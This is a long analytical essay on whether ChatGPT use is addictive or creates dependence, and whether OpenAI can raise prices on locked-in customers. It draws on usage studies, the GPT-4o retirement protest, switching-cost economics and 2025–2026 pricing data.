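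Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, and their use was more problematic. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Long conversations may make people dependent, or people who are already lonely may talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT raises dependence at all.

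The researchers randomly assigned each person a text chatbot or one with a neutral or engaging voice. People with the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Because speaking and typing take different amounts of time, the fairest comparison is between the two voices, and it suggests that a warmer manner lengthened use by about a tenth. Yet among people who spent the same time with ChatGPT, voice users scored slightly lower on dependence than text users. This finding is less reliable than it looks, because the voice affected how long people talked, so comparing people with equal times partly undoes the random assignment.

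In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million ordinary conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection, without any person reading them. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode more closely. Most of these users almost never showed a given sign. Only the top tenth, about 600 people, showed it regularly, and a few of them showed it in more than half of their conversations.

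OpenAI picked these people because they had been among the day's 1,000 heaviest voice users, at a time when ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users, so the study doesn't show that a tenth of all users are attached to ChatGPT. The true share must be much smaller if emotional use goes with heavy use, as it did here, but the study can't measure it. Over the following weeks, signs of emotional use became rarer or stayed level for most of the heavy users and increased for a minority. An increase in most of them would have looked more like the tolerance that people develop to a drug.

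Together, the two studies also show that a correlation can mislead about cause. In ordinary use, most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice, text produced more emotional conversation than either voice did. Most likely, people who wanted an emotional conversation had been choosing voice. Similarly, people prone to dependence could be choosing to use ChatGPT heavily, rather than becoming dependent because of heavy use.

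OpenAI staff co-wrote both papers, and the company has an interest in the answer. But the researchers registered their questions for the trial in advance and published the unwelcome correlation with heavy use.

### Measuring compulsive use

Most other research relies on questionnaires. Dagnino and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, of which more than half were of students and 17 were from China. Nearly all surveyed people only once. The studies of compulsive use consistently link it with depression, loneliness and social anxiety, but a one-time survey can't show whether the chatbot makes people depressed or depressed people turn to the chatbot.

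The questionnaires are a bigger problem. One that Dagnino and colleagues examined mixes a statement about control, "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", with one about attachment, "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend". It also includes a statement about always preferring ChatGPT for finding information, which a user with no problem could agree with. Another study borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Researchers who start from a gambling or social media questionnaire have already assumed that chatbot use resembles those addictions, so they can't use the answers to test whether it does.

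*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* counts at least seven scales for measuring such use. None of those with clear scoring rules can show how many people are addicted. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off, according to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, so it can rank people but can't identify who is dependent. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* defines its "high" category as the top quarter of scorers, so a quarter of the original sample would have landed there even if everyone had used AI sensibly. The paper warns that a high score doesn't mean a person is clinically addicted.

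Even people classed as dependent may not look much like addicts. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared dependent and non-dependent young adults. Asked on a four-point scale whether they felt uneasy, anxious or upset without chatbots, the dependent group gave a median answer of 2 and the others gave 1. Both groups gave a median answer of 1 when asked whether they would be unable to bear losing access. The time people spent with chatbots also corresponded poorly to the dependence they reported.

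### Taking ChatGPT away

Heavy use may only show that a product is good. A person who uses ChatGPT three hours a day may have three hours of work that it does well. Neither hours of use nor Turley's retention figures can show whether users are dependent on it.

A better test is to take the product away. Addicted users should feel cravings and distress, and many should break their promise to abstain, while users who merely find ChatGPT useful should be inconvenienced and do things more slowly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in the summer of 2026, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for messages sent to ChatGPT from any device.

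Those who stopped for two weeks showed no significant change in mood compared with the others. Of the 306 people in that group, 214 abstained throughout and completed the final survey. That is 70% of those who started and 81% of the 263 who completed the survey. Fewer people dropped out of the two-week group than out of the one-day group, though they stood to lose an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for the one-day group.

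This is the best evidence against the idea that ordinary users are addicted, but it has a large gap because the experiment excluded the people most likely to be addicted. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, or about $173 a month, which is nearly nine times the price of Plus. Anyone who found the thought of stopping unbearable would have refused. The experiment shows that most regular users who think they can stop are right.

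The results don't entirely support the defence that people use ChatGPT because it is good for them, either. Those who gave it up for two weeks became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some asked friends or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment ended. Since 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, few can have expected it to affect their social lives. People can overlook the drawbacks of a useful product without being addicted to it.

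A more decisive experiment would raise the payment until even the most reluctant users agreed to stop, and would record their cravings and finished work each day. Zhao and colleagues measured hours of work, which didn't change, but not how much people got done. Researchers could also ask people how much they want to use ChatGPT, compare that with their actual use, and offer them a tool that enforces a limit. Someone who keeps using ChatGPT more than he wants to might welcome the limit, while someone who merely finds it useful has no reason to accept one.

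Price is a less reliable test of dependence. A subscriber who opens ChatGPT every day but would cancel Plus if the fee doubled to $40 probably has a habit, or a service that is worth more than $20 to him but less than $40. He could still use the free version, so cancelling wouldn't prove that he can do without ChatGPT. Staying at $40 wouldn't prove addiction either, because the service might save him several hours a month. For the accusation against OpenAI, though, his willingness to cancel matters more than his state of mind, because the company can't profit from making him dependent if he leaves when it raises the price.

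### Skills that fade

Now take a programmer who hands most of his work to an AI agent and no longer works well without one. He needn't feel any craving. His difficulty could come from two sources, and only one of them is lost skill. Let *b* be the work he could do in a week before he had the agent, *a* what he does with it, and *n* what he can do now if someone takes it away. Then

$$a - n = (a - b) + (b - n)$$

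The left side is how much his output drops when the agent stops working. On the right, *a* − *b* is what the agent adds, and *b* − *n* is the skill he has lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he used to finish 10 tasks a week, finishes 25 with the agent, and can now finish only 8 without it. Without the agent he finishes 17 fewer tasks, 15 because he no longer has its help and 2 because his own skill has declined. Working badly without AI therefore doesn't prove that someone has lost skill, since a carpenter is also slower without a power saw. To detect lost skill, researchers have to compare the programmer with his earlier self, or compare a beginner who learned with AI with one who learned without it.

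Dagnino and colleagues see converging evidence that over-reliance erodes skills and that performance drops when AI is unavailable. But two of the studies they describe looked at actual skills and had contrasting results, and much of the other evidence is students' reports about themselves. In one study, dependent students doubted their abilities when they weren't allowed to use AI, which could mean they had lost skill or only confidence. Dagnino and colleagues also cite evidence that students with AI tools answered more problems correctly but understood the concepts less well, which is closer to failing to learn a skill than to losing one. The evidence gives good reason to worry about students, but it extends to experienced programmers only by analogy.

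Zhao and colleagues found a small hint in a follow-up two weeks after their experiment ended. People who had gone without AI for two weeks felt more competent and more independent than the others, by about 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. The difference hadn't appeared at the end of the two weeks without AI, and nobody tested whether these people actually were more competent.

Reliance is probably the kind of dependence that matters most to OpenAI's income, about half of which comes from businesses. But it isn't necessarily dependence on OpenAI, because a programmer who can't work without an agent may be able to use a competitor's instead.

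### GPT-4o

The people who fought to keep GPT-4o depended on that particular model. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Free users had limited access. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes the protest that followed within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

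Within days Altman relented, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some Plus and Pro users wanted more time to move their work and preferred its warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, although the company soon removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT.

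The 0.1% figure makes the group that chose GPT-4o sound smaller than it was. If OpenAI was counting all its users, most of them couldn't have chosen GPT-4o because they weren't paying. With about 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers, 0.1% would be up to 900,000 people, or nearly 2% of those who had the choice. Some of them may not have been attached to it.

Lai read 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model, and about 13% described a practical need for it, such as a creative business built around how it wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post in a campaign tend to write for effect, so these percentages describe the protest rather than ChatGPT's users in general. Wu collected 61,846 posts over eight months, but those were also posted under the hashtag.

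*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief at losing an attachment rather than a rational judgement that GPT-5 was less capable. This seems too simple, because some protesters complained that GPT-5 was worse at creative work, and a writer whose methods depend on one model's style has a practical reason to object. But some users were also attached to GPT-4o in something like the strict sense. One called it a "safe haven", which is one of the signs of attachment that psychologists look for, and others wrote that they couldn't stop crying. When the final retirement approached, some users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

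In August 2025, free users who had grown attached to GPT-4o had to pay $20 a month to get it back. For them, events did follow the pattern that the critics describe, and this is the closest OpenAI has come to charging people for an attachment.

OpenAI's actions don't fit the pattern well, because a seller who wanted to exploit users' attachment to GPT-4o would have kept the model and charged extra for it. OpenAI first tried to remove it and restored it only after the protest, without raising the price of Plus for those who wanted it. In September 2025, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, and Wu notes that OpenAI presented lower "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements. Six months after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI took it away from the subscribers most attached to it.

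A sceptic could reply that OpenAI kept what had made the model attractive. It used the protesters' feedback to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and let users choose a friendlier tone. To tell whether attachment made OpenAI money, one would need to know how many free users subscribed in August 2025 to get GPT-4o back, and how many of them cancelled when it disappeared in February.

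## Can customers leave if prices rise?

People who missed GPT-4o could get it only from OpenAI. Most other ChatGPT users could ask Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude the same questions, so how much more OpenAI can charge them depends on what they would lose by switching. Evidence from 2026 suggests that businesses and programmers would lose something, but not much, and that OpenAI has had to cut prices to keep them. Researchers know much less about ordinary subscribers.

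### Why a seller starts cheap

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the economics of switching costs, starts with a market in which two identical companies compete for one customer, who will buy a service once now and once later. Neither company can commit now to a later price. Once the customer has chosen one company, switching to the other will take money or effort.

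Suppose the service costs $20 to provide each time, and moving would cost him $15. At the second purchase, the other company can't go below $20 without losing money, so leaving would cost him $35 in total. His supplier can charge him just under $35 and make about $15. Both companies can see this from the start, and both want the $15. They bid the first price down until the customer is no longer worth winning. That happens at $5, where the winner loses $15 on the first sale and earns it back on the second. If *c* is the cost in each period, *p* the price and *s* the switching cost, then

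$$p_1 = c_1 - s = \$5, \qquad p_2 = c_2 + s = \$35, \qquad p_1 + p_2 = c_1 + c_2 = \$40$$

The sevenfold price increase leaves him no worse off, because he pays $40 in all, the same as if he had bought at cost both times.

Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs" and see nothing predatory in the low first price. Banks do something similar when they give gifts to people who open an account. A footnote cites Skott and Jepsen's argument that a tough drug policy may encourage dealers to market aggressively to new users, because it makes changing dealers harder. If they are right, a dealer's free sample is profitable partly because the customer will have trouble finding another dealer.

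### When the early discount is too small

The customer breaks even only if competition forces the company to give up its later profit in advance by charging less at first. If only one company sells a product worth buying in the first period, no rival forces it to cut its price to $5. It could charge the full $20, then $35, for a total of $55. ChatGPT had few serious rivals in its first months, but OpenAI still gave it away.

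A price also can't easily go below zero, because a company that paid people to sign up would attract many who took the money and left. If moving cost $30, competition would otherwise push the first price to minus $10. With the first price stuck at zero, the customer pays nothing and then $50, which is $10 more than he would have paid in total. ChatGPT's free version has this problem. It cost OpenAI roughly $5 to $7 per user in 2025, so a free user's discount that year was at most about that much. If leaving would cost him more, the discount hasn't fully compensated him. Competition among rivals could still help him if they offered better features, but not if they only advertised more.

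In the simplest model, it makes no difference whether the customer thinks ahead, because the companies take later profits into account when they set their first prices. It starts to matter when the companies' costs differ. Suppose that serving him in the second period will cost company A $20 and company B only $10, and that switching costs him $15. If he is with A, he could leave for B at $10 plus the $15 switching cost, so A can charge $25. If he is with B, leaving for A would cost him $20 plus $15, so B can charge $35. A breaks even by charging $15 now and $25 later. A customer who looks ahead will therefore join B only if it charges $5 now, to make up for the $35 later, and he pays $40 in total. One who compares only today's prices will join B at just under $15 and end up paying almost $50.

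A monthly subscriber with no promise about next year's fee could easily make this mistake. A business can protect itself by fixing the later price in a contract. Farrell and Klemperer warn that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a seller can also exploit captive customers by letting quality decline. For example, a contract that fixes the price of a token doesn't fix how many tokens the next model will use to do the same job.

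OpenAI also charges new and old Plus subscribers the same fee, so it can't offer $5 to one and $35 to the other. A company that charges everyone the same price has to compromise between attracting new customers and profiting from existing ones, and a high price becomes more tempting as it gains existing customers. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices on balance. By this reasoning, OpenAI would be most tempted to raise its fees when it has few new people left to sign up.

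### When costs fall

AI companies' costs don't stay at $20. The Information's *Anthropic's Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* (2026) announced one such fall in its title. If the cost in the example drops to $10 in the second period, the first price is still $5, but the second is $25 instead of $35:

$$p_2 = c_2 + s = \$10 + \$15 = \$25$$

The customer now pays $25, only $5 more than the service originally cost to provide, but the company keeps $15 of it. That is a margin of 60%, compared with 43% when the cost stayed at $20.

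With a smaller switching cost, the price doesn't have to rise at all. If switching costs $5, the company opens at $15 and later charges $10 plus $5, which is $15 again. Its margin still goes from minus 33% to plus 33%.

So a steady or falling price doesn't prove that customers are free to leave. If they could leave at no cost, competition would bring the second price down to $10. Finding out whether OpenAI is profiting from captive customers requires comparing its prices with its costs, but the higher margins it forecasts could come from either captive customers or a better product.

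### Rational addiction

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy included craving, which the switching-cost model leaves out, in their theory of rational addiction. In their theory, using an addictive good today makes a person want it more tomorrow. The person knows this and counts the future craving as a drawback of using the good today. A cheap first dose raises later demand even if there are no switching costs.

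*An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1990) tested the theory on smokers. It estimated that a permanent 10% price rise cuts smoking by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run, as habits weaken. A 10% rise that lasts one period cuts smoking by 3% in that period and by 1.5% in the next, when the price is back to normal. It also cuts smoking by 0.7% in the period before, which suggests that smokers start cutting down when they expect a price rise.

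The delay benefits the seller, because a price rise brings in more money at first than it will later. But while the theory explains why a smoker keeps smoking, it doesn't explain why he would keep buying from the same shop. If ten shops on a street sell the same cigarettes, none of them can charge an addict much more than the others do. The same is true for a programmer who relies on an AI agent but can choose which company's agent to use. So even if the critics are right about addiction, the drug-dealer comparison holds only if customers also face a switching cost.

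### What ties customers to OpenAI

Taboga (2026) writes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that individuals who leave one of the big American AI companies would mainly leave behind their past conversations and the personal details the chatbot has picked up from them, which don't transfer easily.

A company has more to lose by switching. It may have built Codex into the system that tests and releases its software, given it access to dozens of other programs, and written instructions and tests to suit the way OpenAI's models behave. Its staff have learned to use Codex. Banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies also need a supplier that documents how it handles data and accepts legal liability, and they would have to approve a new supplier before moving any work.

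Most of these switching costs arise only once, whereas a higher price recurs every month. Suppose a Plus subscriber would pay $60 to avoid the nuisance of switching and expects to use a chatbot for another year. If OpenAI charges him over $5 a month more than an equally good rival, he is better off leaving. For a firm that spends $10 million a year on AI, a 20% overcharge is $2 million a year, enough to pay quite a few engineers to rebuild its software connections for another provider. Metered billing would raise bills most for the heaviest users, but they would also gain the most from leaving.

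Switching models can be very easy technically. Woolf writes that programmers can try a different model on their own code by changing a setting in tools such as OpenCode, or one line of text on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models. Some companies use software that sends each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. The Wall Street Journal reported that such routing could save up to 95%, according to Tom's Hardware. Semafor put the June 2026 price of Anthropic's Fable at roughly 50 times that of V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At that ratio, a firm would have to move about 97% of its tokens from Fable to V4 to save 95%, while moving half would save 49%.

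DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning the company publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that more than 20 companies offered some of these models. A customer who dislikes one company's price can get the same model from another.

### Evidence that customers stay

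In 2025 most customers stayed with expensive models. Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of the market. They found that closed models, which are available only through their makers or licensed partners, accounted for 80% of the tokens at about six times the price of open ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models that scored equally well on standard tests, yet had less than 30% of the use.

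Demirer and colleagues also looked at business customers of Microsoft's cloud service. The share using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still used a single model for over 90% of their work.

This could mean that customers were stuck, or that they liked what they had. Economists have trouble telling the two apart in any market. Farrell and Klemperer mention a study in which American households behaved as if changing breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of a box of any brand, even though switching cereals requires no retraining. OpenRouter's customers could change models with very little effort, so their loyalty to expensive ones probably had more to do with quality or trust. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, similarly found that overall demand responded little to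 price, although hobbyists and some automated software moved quickly to cheaper models.

Demirer and colleagues measured price sensitivity more directly by comparing companies that sold the same model at different prices from day to day. A seller that charged 10% more lost slightly over 10% of its usage. That is a weak response given that customers could buy the identical model elsewhere, but the estimate covers only the short run, when many customers won't have noticed the change. We can also learn little from it about OpenAI, whose models cost the same from Microsoft as from OpenAI itself.

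### Evidence that customers leave

In the first half of 2026, OpenRouter's traffic changed a great deal. Taboga estimated how many tokens went to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, meaning those whose weights the companies keep to themselves:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
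| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies' traffic nearly tripled in six months, but their share fell by almost two-thirds because use of everything else grew more than fifteenfold. Some customers must have moved existing work, but much of the change could have come from new work that started on cheaper models.

The table exaggerates how much business the American companies lost, because it counts tokens, not money. If their tokens still cost six times as much as the others, a 23% share of tokens would be about 64% of spending. OpenRouter also attracts people who like to shop around, and Woolf describes it as the place to go for open-weight models. A firm that is happy with OpenAI can buy from it directly and never appear in these figures.

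There is better evidence on Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, from Ramp, a payments company that sees what its business customers spend. *The AI spending flip* (Axios, 2026) reports that in early December 2025, OpenAI led Anthropic by 60 to 40 in spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time. By March 2026, Anthropic had over 73%. Because these are first-time buyers, the figures don't show anyone leaving OpenAI, but they do show that OpenAI faced real competition for new customers and could lose. In Farrell and Klemperer's model, this competition is supposed to produce the early discount.

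Customers can also switch to a cheaper model from the same supplier. In August, Ramp's data on 70,000 American companies showed that Fable 5, then Anthropic's most expensive model, had levelled off at 11% of their spending on Anthropic's tools (Landymore, 2026, *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore*). Many firms kept Fable 5 for their hardest tasks and used cheaper models, including some of Anthropic's, for the rest.

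Lindy, a startup that sells an AI executive assistant, is the best-known example of a company that switched. Taboga reports that Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. This probably means the requests made by its product, since Tom's Hardware reports that Lindy still uses Anthropic's models for coding. Lindy's founder, Flo Crivello, found DeepSeek V4 as capable as Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, at a tenth of the cost, and said the switch had saved millions of dollars. However, Lindy had been Anthropic's customer, not OpenAI's, and a tenfold price difference would outweigh almost any switching cost. It is much harder to tell whether a 20% price increase would make such a company leave.

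A reader's comment on the Tom's Hardware article describes the same decision on a small scale. The reader had used a programming assistant on a yearly plan until its owner, Microsoft, began charging API prices. The plan's $10 of credit then ran out in about five hours. The reader moved to DeepSeek and spent $3.50 on the next twenty hours of work. This is one anonymous account, but under the critics' theory a dependent customer shouldn't be able to switch like this.

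### Spending caps

Many companies have responded to large bills by limiting what their staff can spend. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) reports that Uber used up its annual budget for Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code in four months, then set a limit of $1,500 a month per employee, with exceptions on request. It also reports that most of the more than 50 other companies SemiAnalysis spoke to had a hard cap. A large aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month, a pharmaceutical company $500, and Workday and Stripe about $2,000.

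Some of the aerospace company's heaviest users used up their $250 in four days. Its managers switched off Anthropic's most expensive option. A travel technology company with 800 engineers made Sonnet the default instead of the larger Opus, though staff could still choose Opus. Employees elsewhere learned to draft their requests in a free Microsoft chatbot and use their metered tokens only for the final version.

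Huang and colleagues think the headlines about runaway bills are overblown. They blame Uber's and Meta's bills on poor incentives, and they found that at many companies most employees never come close to the limit. In Ramp's data, the median company spent $136 per employee a year, while one at the 99th percentile spent almost $90,000. Huang and colleagues saw little risk that the biggest spenders, who provide most of the AI companies' revenue, would cut back in 2026.

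A cap limits the bill, but it protects the customer less from a price rise than it seems to. Suppose an Uber programmer uses his full $1,500, and serving him costs OpenAI $750. If OpenAI doubled its prices, he would get half as many tokens for the same money. OpenAI would still receive $1,500 but would spend only $375 on him, so its profit would rise from $750 to $1,125. The chance that he or his employer would spend the $1,500 elsewhere would stop OpenAI from doing this.

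### The price war with Anthropic

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was worried about losing customers over price. On 4 June, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs* (Morales, 2026) discussed Altman's "huge issue" remark and reported that OpenAI was looking for ways to give customers better value. On 10 June, six days before the Futurism article, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts to win customers from Anthropic. *OpenAI considers drastic price cuts, anticipating war for users with Anthropic* (Christy, 2026), the Reuters story on that report, added that the discussions were still in flux.

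Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) gave a slightly different account the next day. Its sources said that OpenAI expected Anthropic to lower its prices and might cut its own token prices in response. Neither account suggests that OpenAI thought its customers were unable to leave.

In July, Altman signalled a 75% price cut for OpenAI's flagship. *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) linked this to gains by Claude and cheap Chinese models. The largest early cut, at the end of that month, was to the small model, Luna. Woolf points out that without it, Luna would have offered less quality for the money than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) described both American companies as fighting to keep customers who were switching to Chinese alternatives.

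On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both said they were passing on savings from more efficient technology. That may well be true, but companies have little reason to pass on savings to customers who can't leave. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Nolan that the price war was reducing both companies' ability to profit from AI and to raise prices later. *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic by October, so the cuts may have worked.

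### Could the leading companies raise prices together?

A critic could accept all this and still expect prices to rise, since Amazon and Uber also had price wars. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all raised their prices, a customer who left one would face higher prices at the others too. The companies could do this without a secret agreement, because each can see what the others charge.

Something like this has already happened to business customers. Rosenthal notes in *AI's Affordability Crisis* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft moved them from subscriptions to billing by the token. The chief executive of one small company told the Financial Times that the company's spending rose sevenfold on the first day after Anthropic made the change. The Decoder reports that work that used to cost $200 a month could now cost several thousand. The companies also avoided competing on list prices in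 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a closed model changed in fewer than 2% of weeks, and that a new version often came out at the same price as the old one. Before they sell shares to the public, OpenAI and Anthropic both have to convince investors that they can make money.

The September cuts are the best evidence against the critic. Both companies had just as much reason to want higher prices then, but both had to cut them. If the three leaders raised their prices together, every open-weight model would become more attractive. Dozens of hosting companies run these models, and any of them can gain customers by charging less, so the leaders couldn't rely on them all to raise prices too.

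Open-weight models limit how much OpenAI can charge, but less than their prices suggest. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, came close to the best American models, but Taboga reports that running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it produced text at about half the speed. Moonshot soon had to stop taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough computers. Many firms also won't send their data to a company that has to cooperate with Chinese intelligence. They can run the published model themselves or rent it from an American host, but they lose some of the guarantees and support that OpenAI sells.

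If the leading companies raised prices together, they could therefore charge at most the open model's price, plus the cost of switching, plus whatever their better quality is worth to the customer. Suppose an open model does a job for $1, switching costs $2 per job when spread over all of a firm's jobs, and a better result is worth $4. The leaders could then charge up to $7 for the job. The firm would pay only $2 of that because it was stuck, and $4 because the product was better, an amount that shrinks as open models improve.

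Most of this evidence concerns businesses and programmers. Demirer and colleagues deliberately left out people who use ChatGPT directly, and OpenRouter hardly serves them. Ordinary subscribers have less to move than companies do, and Google's cheapest paid plan costs about a quarter as much as Plus. They may never compare the two plans, since saving $15 a month matters less to them than saving millions did to Lindy. But if OpenAI raised the price of Plus sharply, they could switch in an afternoon, except for the few who want a particular model as much as the GPT-4o protesters did.

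## Have OpenAI's prices gone up?

OpenAI has never raised the monthly fee for Plus or for the $200 Pro plan. But its best models now cost more per token than its best models did in the summer of 2025, and large companies have lost a discount on programming work. OpenAI also changed its subscribers' allowances several times in the autumn of 2026. The price of a given level of ability, however, has fallen steeply. So the critics' prediction of later price rises has come true for only some customers.

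### How a price can rise without a higher fee

A company can simply charge a higher fee. It can also leave the fee alone and provide less for it, which customers are slower to notice. Take a subscriber who uses up his allowance every month. Let *P* be his fee, *V* the value of the allowance at API prices, *t* the number of tokens a typical task needs, and *q* the API price of a token. He can finish *V*/(*tq*) tasks, so each one costs him

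$$\frac{P}{V/(tq)} = \frac{Ptq}{V}$$

A subscriber pays more per task if OpenAI raises the fee or the token price, or shrinks the allowance, or if a new model needs more tokens for the same job. Moving him from a flat fee to a meter would make him pay *tq* per task and multiply his bill by *V*/*P*. The $14,000 that SemiAnalysis measured on the $200 plan in June gives a factor of 70.

For a light user, only the fee matters. Someone who asks ten questions a day never uses up the Plus allowance, so it makes no difference to him whether his $20 buys an allowance worth $700 or $350.

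Advertisements don't fit into the formula, because they cost the user attention and not money.

### Fees and advertisements

These were OpenAI's plans for individuals in the United States at the start of December 2026:

| Plan | Monthly fee | On sale since | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | November 2022 | Yes, since February 2026 |
| Go | $8 | January 2026 | Yes, since February 2026 |
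| Plus | $20 | February 2023 | No |
| Pro 100 | $100 | spring 2026 | No |
| Pro 200 | $200 | December 2024 | No |
| Pro 500 | $500 | September 2026 | No |

Plus still costs $20, which is roughly a tenth less after inflation than when OpenAI introduced it, and the plan now includes Codex and much better models. The lowest price for a paid plan has also fallen from $20 to $8, though the $8 plan, Go, shows advertisements.

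The expensive new plans don't raise anyone's existing fee, but they let OpenAI reserve improvements for people who pay more. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* explains that Pro 500 is the only Pro plan with Ultrafast, a quicker way of running the company's largest model. At launch, Pro 200 subscribers couldn't get it even by buying extra credits.

Four years after ChatGPT's release, the free users the Reddit user had in mind still pay nothing, except for the few who subscribed to get GPT-4o back. Advertising is the only new burden OpenAI has placed on all of them.

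### Free offers with an end date

Two of OpenAI's promotions were more like free samples than the free version is, because they had an end date. In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. From 4 November 2025, it gave a free year of Go to people in India who signed up. Go otherwise cost 399 rupees a month, or about $4.50. The first of those free years ended in November 2026.

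When such an offer ends, the price rises from almost nothing to the ordinary price. That alone is no worse than a newspaper's trial subscription, since an Indian customer could see the 399-rupee price from the start and can return to the free version. It would be more damaging if OpenAI charged former trial users more than newcomers or made cancelling difficult.

The agencies are in a weaker position, because a civil servant who has built a year of work around ChatGPT can't switch suppliers without approval. But Anthropic and Google made almost identical offers to the government that same month, so an agency could try all three before paying full price for any. The most useful figures would be the price at which agencies renewed and the share of Indian users who went on to pay, though even a high share wouldn't show whether users paid because they depended on ChatGPT or because they were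 satisfied with it.

### The price of a token

OpenAI's API prices are public. The table below lists them as of each model's launch. The last column shows what they would cost the light user from the earlier example, who sends 300,000 tokens a month and gets 150,000 back.

| Flagship model | Launch | $ per million tokens sent | $ per million tokens written | Light user's month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
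| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 30.00 | 60.00 | $18.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 10.00 | 30.00 | $7.50 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5.00 | 15.00 | $3.75 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.25 | 10.00 | $1.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1.75 | 14.00 | $2.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 2.50 | 15.00 | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5.00 | 30.00 | $6.00 |

The price of OpenAI's best general model fell by about 90% over two and a half years. It has since more than tripled, and almost three-quarters of that increase came when GPT-5.5 launched at twice the price of GPT-5.4.

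Prices rose again with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released at the start of September 2026. The AI Downside's *‘Expensive AF’* (2026), a post on a small anonymous blog that collects complaints from the forum Hacker News, puts Astra's token price at roughly 2.5 times that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol cost the same as GPT-5.5, the light user would pay $15 a month for Astra, not far below the $18 of 2023.

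The difference is much more visible with agents than with a few daily questions. One Hacker News user gave Astra $10 to spend and hit a spending limit mid-task after it had used $3.50. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gavois, 2026), published on the French technology site Next, reports a more extreme case in its headline, a single request that cost up to $33.

Customers who don't need the newest model can now pay far less. The light user's month costs 24 cents on Luna, OpenAI's small model, which is one seventy-fifth of what it cost on GPT-4, a much weaker model. Even buyers who wanted a model near the top of the range could avoid Astra's price. One commenter quoted by The AI Downside pointed out that the older Sol got the same score on an index of intelligence for about 40% of the money. Later in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna at much lower API prices.

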